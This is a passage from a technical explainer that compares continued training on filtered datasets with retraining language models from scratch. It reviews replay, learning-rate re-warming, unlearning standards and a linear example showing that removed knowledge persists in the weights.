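# Fine-tuning on filtered data versus retraining from scratch

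## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

A developer may change a language model's training data because a licence runs out, a better source turns up, or a safety team decides that the model should not learn from certain documents, such as papers on making viruses spread more easily. To bring the model into line with the changed data, the developer can train a new model from scratch on that data or continue training the old one. Continued training costs far less, but how well it substitutes for retraining depends on what the developer wanted the change to achieve.

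### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called weights or parameters) that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The model processes text in tokens, which are about as long as a word or part of a word. Training begins with random weights. At each step, the training software runs a batch of text through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The learning rate controls the size of those shifts.

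Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, says it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. Towards the end, many developers switch from general web text to a smaller selection with more code, science and worked reasoning, and lower the learning rate to nearly zero. *ReMiT* (2026) describes this phase, known as annealing or midtraining, and Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, report that leading systems use such phases widely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and applies the word to any stage between pretraining and posttraining, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining.

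Most of what follows concerns fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model's weights by training it briefly on a narrow dataset, such as a collection of good answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning is the short form of continued training, which is any further training from existing weights, whether it lasts an hour or a month.

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. The Pythia models, a family built for studying training, come with 154 checkpoints per run: one of the random starting weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one for every thousand steps up to 143,000 (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). A developer can resume training from a checkpoint partway through a run, using different data.

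A data filter determines which documents a model trains on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to keep biology with possible weapons uses out of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Documents containing two or more terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms went to a small text classifier, which predicted whether they were really about the unwanted topic. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a mixed test set, the blocklist alone found about 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The removed data therefore differ from the dangerous data, because they include many harmless documents and lack a few harmful ones.

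### Two procedures, one dataset

Both procedures use the retained data, the documents the filter leaves in. To retrain from scratch, the developer starts with new random weights and repeats pretraining, annealing and fine-tuning on the retained data alone. To continue training, the developer loads a checkpoint of the old model, normally the last one, and trains it on some or all of the retained data for as long as the budget allows.

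The old weights already contain whatever the model learned from the removed documents. Ordinary continued training on the filtered data doesn't target that learning, so any forgetting is a side effect of learning other things. Unlearning methods try to remove it deliberately, for instance by adjusting the weights so that the model's predictions on the removed documents get worse.

Continued training is also standard industry practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who keep large models current through repeated fine-tuning, without a second pretraining run. That is a sensible way to add recent facts, but its success there is no evidence about whether it can remove something a model has already learned.

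### The formal reference point

If D is the original dataset and F is the part removed, the retained data are D without F, written D \ F. The natural target is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from D \ F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define a match to this target in *Position*. Train(S) denotes the training procedure, with all its randomness, applied to a dataset S. A method that starts from the old model matches retraining exactly if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as those from Train(D \ F). It matches approximately if the distance between the two distributions, on a stated measure, stays below a stated tolerance.

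The definition refers to a distribution because training is partly random. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches, so two runs on identical data end with different weights (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*). Van der Wal and colleagues compared the behaviour of models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was much the same across seeds, apart from two runs in which training had become unstable. On individual multiple-choice questions, however, two seeds agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two retrained models would therefore differ on many questions, so requiring continued training to reproduce one particular retrained model would set a standard that retraining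 itself doesn't meet.

Triantafillou and colleagues make "approximately" precise with two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set A of possible models, the definition requires

Pr[retrained model in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[updated model in A] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. It is easiest to read as a guessing game. An examiner receives a model and has to say whether it came from retraining or from the shortcut. If ε and δ are both zero, the examiner can do no better than toss a coin. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an examiner who errs equally often in both directions can be right at most about 52% of the time. At ε = 1 the ceiling is 73%, which is already a poor disguise.

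Estimating ε takes many models. Triantafillou and colleagues ran a public competition with a network that predicts people's ages from photographs, and for each method they repeated both the retraining and the shortcut many times with new seeds. With a large language model, the developer hopes to avoid retraining even once, so researchers settle for comparing outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) measure the average squared distance between two models' predictions over a test set and call the models equivalent if it falls below a tolerance.

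D \ F does not fully determine the target, because the order of training also matters. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied an identical unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. The damage to the models' school-mathematics scores differed by more than 20% depending on the order. They also proved, for a simplified linear model trained in two stages, that the gap between models trained in different orders grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so the models cannot both end up near the same retrained model. This result applies only to methods that use the removed data alone, so it does not show that continued training on retained data must fail. But calling any model "the retrained model" still requires specifying the training procedure, including its stages and their order.

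The comparison also has to specify the amount of training. Removing 8% of a dataset's documents leaves less text, so the developer has to decide whether to train for less time, repeat some documents or add new ones. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some, making slightly more than one pass over the filtered text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. In one variant, they also replaced documents removed from the annealing mixture with other scientific text. These choices are reasonable, but each defines a slightly different target.

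### Four standards

Most developers need something narrower than a model that an ideal examiner could not distinguish from a retrained one. There are four such narrower goals, which discussions of the subject tend to conflate.

The easiest kind of match to state is equal general ability, meaning that the updated model scores as well as a retrained one on broad tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. Small gaps in these scores can be due to chance. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, 0.57 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 2.15 on COPA, which has only a hundred questions. When a developer compares one run with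 one other run, a gap must be nearly three times the standard deviation before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which is roughly 0.6 points on HellaSwag and 6 on COPA. These thresholds are probably too low for comparing an updated model with a retrained one, because all ten runs read the data in the same order, and filtering a dataset changes the order too.

Absence of the removed knowledge is harder to test. Yoon and colleagues explain why wrong answers to questions on the forbidden topic are not enough to show it. A model that refuses every such question gets the lowest possible score, while a retrained model would still get some right from what it learned elsewhere. The updated model's score should therefore be compared with the retrained model's, which is rarely zero. A model can also score low while the knowledge is still in its weights. If a little further training brings the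 knowledge back, an effect known as relearning, it was suppressed rather than absent. A retrained model can learn the topic too if trained on the right documents, so the second standard is met only when the updated model needs about as much further training as the retrained one to learn it.

A model's conduct, as distinct from its knowledge, is what it tends to do: whether it refuses a harmful request, whether it insults people, what principles its answers reflect. The updated model matches the retrained one in conduct if it behaves the same way across the situations that matter, once both have gone through the same later fine-tuning. Knowledge and conduct should be tested separately because filters may affect them differently. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents removes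 the facts, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge to appear. They suggest this to explain why other researchers had disappointing results from filtering toxic text. Their explanation is plausible enough that a test of knowledge should not be used to draw conclusions about conduct.

The last standard is a true claim that the model never saw F, meaning that no training step on the way to its present weights used a document from F. This is a fact about the model's history, and no test of its behaviour can establish it. Suppose an update were so good that the examiner in the guessing game could only toss a coin. The claim would still be false. What supports it is a record of which data went into which run. Continued training can satisfy it in one case, when it starts from a checkpoint that predates the first removed document. The claim also promises less than it may seem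 to. A model that never saw F may have learned the same facts from documents that the filter missed, so it can meet the fourth standard and still know things that the safety team wanted gone. (Whether anything short of a match with retraining deserves the name "unlearning" is a separate dispute.)

Two models can match in general ability but differ in what they know. The simplest case is a developer who filters the dataset but leaves the old model unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models needed for this comparison, one on unfiltered data and four from scratch on differently filtered versions. The unfiltered model averaged 56.05% on four general tests, within the filtered models' range of 55.53% to 57.88%, so it already counts as a match by the first standard, ability. On questions that stand in for knowledge useful to a bioweapons effort, it scored 39.66%, while the filtered models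 scored 29.90% to 30.97%. Guessing among four options would yield about 25%, so the filtered models lacked most of the knowledge the unfiltered model showed above guessing, a difference the general tests did not reveal.

### What a run costs

Researchers estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

C = 6PD

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D, in this formula only, the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the rule, for fine-tuning on example answers as well as for pretraining.

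The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.86 billion parameters by exact count and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the formula gives 2.26 × 10²² operations. O'Brien and colleagues measured more, about 8.32PD or 3.14 × 10²² operations, mainly because their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Part of the gap may also come from the formula itself, since *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted operations in more detail and found 12% more than 6PD for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% more for a 70-billion-parameter model.

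The exact multiplier matters less for choosing between the two procedures than that compute rises in proportion to tokens. The table applies 6PD to the same 6.86-billion-parameter model. Its last row is for the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues later used when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology.

| Training | Tokens | Operations by 6PD | Share of full run |
|---|---|---|---|
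| Full run from random weights | 550 billion | 2.26 × 10²² | 100% |
| Annealing stage only | 50 billion | 2.06 × 10²¹ | 9% |
| Fine-tuning on a small corpus | 305 million | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ | 0.06% |

O'Brien and colleagues report that building their classifier and running it over the data took 0.83% of the training computation. Almost all the expense of changing a filter and retraining therefore comes from the retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

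## Does continued training reach the general ability of a retrained model?

Continued training mostly reaches the general ability of a retrained model. In tests on language models of up to 10 billion parameters, continuing training on a large new dataset gave nearly the same average scores as retraining from scratch on the old and new data together, with half the computation or less. This result depends on how the developer sets the learning rate and mixes the data, and there were some losses despite the similar averages, one of them large. Other tests suggest that very long pretraining makes a model harder to improve with further training.

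### Re-warming, re-decay and replay

A developer who continues training starts from a model whose learning rate has already fallen close to its minimum. At that rate, each batch barely changes the weights, which helps at the end of a run but is a handicap when starting a new one. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) tested raising the learning rate again, which they called re-warming. Many of the same researchers developed re-warming into a full recipe and compared the results with retraining in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024).

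Both groups used the schedule that many large models follow. The learning rate η climbs in a straight line to a maximum, usually within the first 1% of the steps, and then follows half a cosine wave down to a minimum:

η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πu)

Here u is the fraction of the descent already completed, so η equals η_max when u = 0 and η_min when u = 1. In the first runs of Ibrahim and colleagues, the maximum was 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the minimum a tenth of that. Their recipe for continuing has four steps:

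1. Load the last checkpoint and reset the optimizer, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past adjustments.
2. Raise the learning rate back to its old maximum over the first 1% of the new steps.
3. Let it fall along the same curve, timed to reach the minimum as the new data run out.
4. Fill a fixed share of every batch with old training data (replay), and leave out the same amount of new data so that the computation stays equal.

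The experiments started from models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection from 2020. Some runs continued on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from overlapping sources, and others on 200 billion tokens of German web text. The main measure was the loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A loss of 1.87 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15.4%, and 1.89 to about 15.1%.

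Without re-warming the learning rate, a model forgets little but also learns less. When Ibrahim and colleagues held the rate at its minimum, a 405-million-parameter model kept more of its performance on the Pile than any other variant, but it learned the new text less well than models with a re-warmed rate. The disadvantage takes time to appear. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, a model with a constant learning rate was ahead on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens, but by 200 billion even a model trained from random weights on SlimPajama alone had caught up. They note that continuing at a constant rate and stopping early is an efficient way to adapt a model, so a developer with a small update may do better to skip the re-warming.

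Leaving out the decay is also a mistake. If the learning rate rises to its maximum and stays there, every batch keeps moving the weights a long way. The model trained this way ended well behind the re-warmed and re-decayed models on the new text. On SlimPajama, it did worse than the model whose learning rate had never risen.

The length of the learning-rate warm-up hardly matters. Ibrahim and colleagues tried warm-ups of 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of training steps and found little difference after 50 billion tokens, although the loss briefly spiked with no warm-up. The maximum learning rate has a larger effect, because raising it makes the model learn more of the new data and forget more of the old.

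Without replay, forgetting can be severe. The table gives the results for the 405-million-parameter model that moved from the Pile to German.

| Share of replay | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

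Before the German training, the loss on the Pile was 2.17. Using 1% replay of old text prevented about half of the rise in that loss and barely hurt performance in German, and 25% replay was enough to match the retrained model's average. The English-to-English change needed less replay. The loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 without replay and by only 0.06 with 5% replay. Replay can't fix every way of presenting the data. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they fed the model SlimPajama one source at a time, and they advise updating on a mixture.

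### Avoiding the cost of re-warming

Re-warming the learning rate does some harm itself. To separate this harm from the effect of unfamiliar text, both groups re-warmed a model and continued training it on the Pile. The loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.1 at the original maximum rate and 0.2 at twice that rate, then fell slowly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the larger steps push the weights out of the low point they had reached, and that as the rate falls, the weights drift back towards the same point.

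Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tried schedules that postpone the final decay. The learning rate warms up once, falls to a moderate constant value, and stays there while new data arrive. When the developer wants a finished model, a short annealing phase lowers the rate to its minimum. The developer releases the annealed copy but resumes training from the checkpoint saved just before annealing, so the rate never has to rise again. Models with 405 million parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama with two such schedules, reached about the same final loss as one trained with the cosine schedule. When the text was split into three parts of 100 billion tokens each, the loss jumped at each boundary because the optimizer had been reset, but it recovered immediately.

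That is encouraging but limited evidence, since all three instalments came from the same source and the model was small. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that over a longer period, a constant learning rate may prove worse than repeatedly raising and lowering it. But they also cite a large practical case in which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, resumed training DeepSeek-V2 from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed, adding 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The new model was much better at programming and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

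Another way to avoid the harm is to keep the learning rate low. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia took a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it for another 300 billion. They started at the original run's minimum learning rate and decayed it to a hundredth of that value. Every version with a warm-up scored lower. A schedule with a long constant phase also scored lower, which they attribute to changing the type of schedule between the two runs.

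Their advice appears to contradict the recipe of Ibrahim and colleagues, but the two groups had different tasks. Almost all the text in the Nvidia experiment came from sources the model had already trained on. The only new source was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers. With so little unfamiliar text to adapt to, the model suffers the damage from re-warming without much of the benefit. Re-warming has more benefit when the model is training on hundreds of billions of tokens from a new language. This evidence suggests re-warming in proportion to how much new material the model has to learn.

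Parmar and colleagues also ordered the data carefully. They began with a mixture close to the original one but with more weight on high-quality sources, and switched to a mixture with the questions and answers once the learning rate had dropped to a fifth of its starting value. The average score on four tests rose from 48.9 to 56.1, while training on 300 billion more tokens of the original mixture raised it only to 51.5. Extending their method to a trillion tokens raised the score to 56.8. Despite the paper's title, they trained no model from scratch for comparison. Their experiment shows that a developer can improve a finished model considerably with under 4% as many tokens as its original training used, but it doesn't show whether a retrained model would have scored higher.

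### Direct comparisons with retraining

Before today's large models, Lialin, Goel and colleagues (2020) compared fine-tuning with retraining in *Update Frequently, Update Fast*. They studied systems that turn a spoken request to a voice assistant into a formal command. They held back most of the examples of one kind of command, trained a model, and then added the missing examples. In one test, on weather requests, a model retrained on everything got 95% of all commands exactly right. Fine-tuning the old model on only the new examples lowered its score from 92% to 67%. When the fine-tuning also reused old examples, the model reached 94% with about a tenth of the training steps. They also warned that an average can rise while particular kinds of command get worse, so they counted the kinds that did.

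For large language models, Ibrahim and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test. They compared continued training, which takes less compute, with retraining on the old and new data together, which they treated as the best result a developer could hope for.

| Model and change of data | Replay | Tokens in the new run: continued / retrained | Average loss: continued / retrained | Average on English tests: continued / retrained |
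|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million parameters, Pile to SlimPajama | 5% | 300 / 600 billion | 2.37 / 2.35 | 35.14 / 34.30 |
| 405 million parameters, Pile to German | 25% | 200 / 500 billion | 1.75 / 1.75 | 32.48 / 32.43 |
| 10 billion parameters, Pile to SlimPajama | 5% | 300 / 600 billion | 1.89 / 1.87 | 47.68 / 48.00 |

The saving in the third column excludes the training of the old model. This is the right way to count for a developer who already has a finished model, because the money for the first run is already spent. Someone who had to train both stages would process 600 billion tokens either way in the first and last rows.

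The gap of 0.02 at 10 billion parameters is small, but it is a fair part of the gain from doubling the training text. A retrained model that read both datasets had a loss only 0.03 lower on each than a model that read that dataset alone. The gap also averages two opposite differences. The continued model was worse on the old text (1.79 against 1.72) and slightly better on the new (2.00 against 2.02), as one would expect of a model that finished on SlimPajama. More replay shifts this balance, and at 405 million parameters, batches that were half old text brought the average loss to 2.35, the same as retraining.

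There is a much larger gap in the test scores. On the MMLU exam questions, the retrained 10-billion-parameter model scored 37.78 and the continued one 28.79, where guessing gives about 25. Judging by the seed experiment of Madaan and colleagues, chance rarely produces a gap of more than about 1.6 points on that test. On the other twelve scores, the continued model was slightly ahead, averaging 49.25 against 48.85, so the overall averages are nearly equal despite the nine-point gap on MMLU.

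Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the deficit to the limited amount of training data. That may be right, since models of the same size that trained on only one of the two datasets also scored about 27. The retrained model may have been the first to reach the point where it could do much better than guess. They add that another team later used the recipe, with 60% replay over 50 billion tokens, and saw MMLU scores rise. But improving on the starting model is a weaker result than matching a retrained one, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Until someone repeats the comparison at a scale where MMLU scores are well above guessing, a developer who cares about academic knowledge has reason to test for it separately.

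When a developer wants to replace the old dataset and doesn't mind if the model forgets it, the proper comparison is with a model trained from scratch on the new dataset alone. Gupta and colleagues made this comparison with a 410-million-parameter model, and all their re-warmed models finished with a lower loss on SlimPajama than the model trained only on SlimPajama. At 10 billion parameters, the continued model averaged 47.68 on the tests, compared with 45.37 for a model trained only on SlimPajama. The continued models had roughly twice as much training, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of the method, but they do show that the earlier training was still useful after the switch to other data.

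### Eleven years of updates

Updating a model repeatedly is harder than updating it once. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated a developer who updates a model every month from May 2013 to July 2024, using 114 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then continued training it on an equal amount of text from each later snapshot in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with cutoff dates about two years apart, each on text from every month up to its cutoff.

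The best overall schedule on this web text used replay for half of each month's portion and lowered the peak learning rate from month to month. Among schedules that kept the peak fixed after the first month, the best value was a thirtieth of the first month's peak, far less re-warming than Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. This fits the rule that small updates need little re-warming, since each monthly portion was at most about 3 billion tokens.

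The continued model, trained on 440 billion tokens in total, had a loss within 0.001 of the retrained series on text from past months and a lower loss on text from the current month. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many. Without replay, the continued model did best on the current month, but its loss on older text was 0.08 higher than that of the retrained series.

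The design favoured the continued model in two ways. It received new text every month, whereas a retrained model could be almost two years out of date by the time its successor appeared. It had also processed 440 billion tokens by the end, twice as many as the last retrained model. When Li and colleagues cut the continued run to 220 billion tokens, its loss was higher than the retrained series' by about 0.03 on older text and 0.02 on current text. The continued model therefore matched retraining by using some of the compute it saved for extra training.

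On a fixed set of 22 tests of general ability, the retrained model stayed ahead, with an average of 50.6. The schedule that had done best on web text scored 49.3, and a version with replay but no monthly decline in the peak rate scored 50.1. Repeated runs of one method varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the first gap is probably real and the second could be chance. Li and colleagues also trained the May 2013 model on all the later months mixed together, and it reached 49.9. They suggest that the remaining gap of 0.7 points may come from starting with weights fitted to 2013 text, but the gap is too small to be sure it is real.

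The best amount of replay varied with the subject. Replay improved predictions on the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995. It worsened predictions for PyTorch, which appeared in 2016, and the old snapshots contained nothing useful about it. Every continued model trailed the retrained series by at least 0.02 on NumPy, but the best continued models beat it on PyTorch. Li and colleagues found no method that outperformed retraining on every test.

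### When old weights are a handicap

Earlier training looks like an asset in all the results so far, but researchers in image recognition have found cases where it is a burden. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) considered a dataset that grows in instalments. After each instalment, they either retrained a network from scratch on everything collected so far or continued training the existing one on the same data, which they called a warm start. The warm-started network did significantly worse, according to the summary of their findings in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022). Forgetting can't explain this, since the network still had all the old images to train on. Researchers call the problem a loss of plasticity, meaning that trained weights learn new material less readily than fresh ones.

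Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, moves the weights part of the way back to a random start:

θ_new = λ θ_old + γ θ_random

Here θ_old is the trained weights, θ_random is a set of new random weights, and λ and γ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 and γ = 0 gives an ordinary warm start, and setting λ = 0 and γ = 1 gives retraining. With values in between, the network keeps the pattern of what it has learned but makes less confident predictions. Ash and Adams attribute the method's benefit to this lower confidence. A warm-started network already gets the old images right, so they produce small corrections and the new images dominate training. Shrinking the weights raises the error on both groups and brings their influence closer to balance. In their experiments, networks trained this way did better than retrained ones.

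Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, confirmed that continued training can end less accurate than retraining and that shrink-and-perturb can fix this. They trained a network on 70 of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 image collection, then continued on all 100, with every old image still available. Ordinary continued training reached 65.26% accuracy, against 65.92% for retraining, and shrink-and-perturb raised it to 66.43%. The gap between ordinary continued training and retraining was about 2 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and absent on a collection of product photographs. Their measurements cast some doubt on Ash and Adams's explanation. The old images produced smaller corrections only for about the first 100 steps, and filling batches with equal numbers of old and new images made no difference.

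Verwimp and colleagues then added three more changes. They penalised weights for moving away from their original random values, used the easiest and hardest old images less often, and lowered the learning rate faster. The combination matched retraining with up to 2.7 times less computation. Some of these changes also improve a network trained from scratch. When both networks used shrink-and-perturb, the penalty and the image selection, but not the faster schedule, the continued network reached 69.47% and the one trained from scratch reached 68.31%, though the continued network had more training in total.

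The evidence of a similar penalty in language models is mixed. Gupta and colleagues looked for a loss of plasticity by continuing from earlier checkpoints of their 410-million-parameter model, which should have been more adaptable. Those checkpoints did no better than the last one. Other researchers have found problems in models trained for much longer. Li and colleagues use as their reference a common rule of thumb that 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers often go far beyond it because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run. Researchers call such models overtrained.

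Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. After tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining goes on, so that a change of the same size to the weights does more damage to what it can already do. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, found something similar at lower ratios of pretraining tokens to parameters. General ability levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and pretraining beyond that sometimes made the models worse at particular tasks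 after fine-tuning.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied the case closest to continued pretraining, in which a second long run starts from the weights of the first. They report that the second run gains less from its additional text when the base model is overtrained. They offer formulas to help developers plan for this reduced gain, but none of the techniques they tried removed the problem entirely. More recently, *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) examined reused weights, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examined the learning rate's role in overtraining.

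### Why the successes and the penalties can both hold

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The image networks trained many times on a small set of pictures, until they fitted much of it very closely, while the language models of Ibrahim and colleagues trained on most of their text only once. Repeated passes plausibly make the weights harder to change than a single pass does, although neither group tested this.

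Ibrahim and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, without instruction tuning. Neither comparison could have detected the damage that Springer and colleagues describe, because it appears only after such tuning. Two models with the same loss might still respond differently to the fine-tuning that turns them into products. A developer who wants to know whether an updated model matches a retrained one would therefore need to compare them after that fine-tuning as well.

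The amount of earlier training relative to the model's size matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues' 10-billion-parameter model had been trained on about 31 tokens per parameter before continued training began, compared with around 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Ibrahim and colleagues' 405-million-parameter model seems to be an exception, since it had been trained on about 740 tokens per parameter and still matched the retrained model. But the retrained model at that size had the same loss on each dataset as a model trained on that dataset alone, so it gained nothing from training on both. If the small model had little room left to improve, both methods would reach the same loss, and the match would be weak evidence about larger models. At 10 billion parameters, the retrained model did gain from the extra text, and the continued model scored lower than it on MMLU.

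Saturation is a problem for a developer who wants a second run to add a great deal of ability, but one who has only filtered the dataset mostly wants to keep the ability the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model already scored within the range of its filtered counterparts on general tests, so continued training would only need to preserve its general ability. That model was trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, at the lower edge of the plateau in *EvoLM* and far below the level at which Springer and colleagues found damage.

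### What carries over to a filtered dataset

Most of these experiments add data or replace one dataset with another, and measure loss and test scores. None of the comparisons removes a set of documents and tests whether the updated model has lost what it had learned from them. Lialin and colleagues say that they did not examine new data that correct the old.

Training on filtered data is also unusual because the retained data contain nothing new. The closest experiments continued training a model on its original data. After the learning rate was re-warmed, the models of Gupta and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues got worse and were slow to recover, whereas the Nvidia model, trained at a low and falling rate, improved from 48.9 to 51.5. For general ability alone, a low learning rate with no re-warming is probably the better choice after filtering. Replay can use only the retained data,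 since the original mixture would bring back the removed documents.

Those choices would make a match in general ability likely, but they preserve ability by limiting how much the model forgets, and someone who filters out dangerous material wants the model to forget that material. Even the models trained without replay kept some effects of the earlier data. After 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, the 10-billion-parameter model first trained on the Pile had a loss of 1.98 on Pile text, compared with 2.08 for a model trained only on SlimPajama.

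## Does further training on filtered data remove what a model has already learned?

Further training on filtered data removes some of what a model has learned, but slowly and unreliably. The procedure doesn't specifically target what the model learned from the documents that were filtered out. Explicit unlearning methods target that knowledge and suppress it much faster, but in several experiments a small amount of training on harmless data restored some of it.

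### Leaving data out and training against it

Once a filter takes documents out, the training software no longer computes any error on them, so no step pushes the model's predictions on those documents either up or down. Writing R for the retained data, F for the removed data, θ for the weights and L for the average loss, the two kinds of update minimise different things:

continued training: L_R(θ)

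a typical unlearning method: L_R(θ) − λL_F(θ)

The number λ sets how strongly the unlearning method worsens predictions on F. Continued training has no term that worsens predictions on F. If two models predict R equally well, they have the same loss even if one remembers all of F and the other never learned it, so continued training does not favour the model that never learned F.

Any forgetting therefore comes from interference or weight decay. Interference occurs when a change that improves predictions on retained text also disturbs weights that store something learned from F. Weight decay, a routine part of training, shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, so a weight slowly fades if training on the retained data never reinforces it.

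### A linear example

A model with two weights is enough to show how further training differs from retraining from scratch. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each training step changes the weights by −η(y − t)x, a multiple of the input x, where t is the target and η is the learning rate. Let the retained data be the single input (1, 0) and the removed data the single input (0.6, 0.8), both with a target of 1.

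Consistent with this, a linear model trained to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) learns w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. If (0.6, 0.8) is then filtered out, further training on (1, 0) changes nothing, because the model already outputs 1 for that input and the error is zero. Even if some error remained, each update would be a multiple of (1, 0), so w₂ would stay at 0.5 regardless of the learning rate or the length of training. Training from zero on (1, 0) alone gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

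| Training | Weights | Output on retained input | Output on removed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both inputs | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| On both, then on the retained input | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| From zero on the retained input | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |

The retrained model outputs 0.6 on an input it was not trained on because that input overlaps with the retained one in its first feature. This part can be inferred from the retained data, much as a reader of ordinary microbiology could work out something about a dangerous pathogen. The other 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) came from F. An update that matches retraining lowers the output to 0.6, while one that pushes it to zero also removes what the retrained model learned from the retained data.

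Weight decay would eventually close the gap. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction η × 0.1, and the learning rate η is 3 × 10⁻⁴ (the peak rate in the first runs of Ibrahim and colleagues), w₂ halves about every 23,000 steps. Training typically ends at a tenth of the peak rate, where halving takes about 230,000 steps, more than the 143,000 in a Pythia model's whole run. So the low learning rate that best preserves general ability after filtering also preserves what the model learned from F.

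Interference occurs only when retained data conflict with the removed data. Suppose the retained set also contains the input (0, 1) with a target of 0. No pair of weights now fits all three inputs, and training on all of them gives the weights (1.12, 0.16), with an output of 0.8 on the removed input. When the developer drops that input and continues training, the weights move to (1, 0) and the output falls to 0.6. Retraining from scratch would give the same weights, because the retained data now determine both of them. How much a model forgets when F is left out of further training depends on how tightly the retained data constrain the weights in which it stored F.

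### Where real networks differ

Language models resemble both versions of the example. Some of what they learn from F conflicts with ordinary text or shares weights with it, and training on ordinary text will gradually remove that. A technical fact that appears in a few documents and contradicts nothing elsewhere is closer to the first version, in which training on the retained data does not affect w₂.

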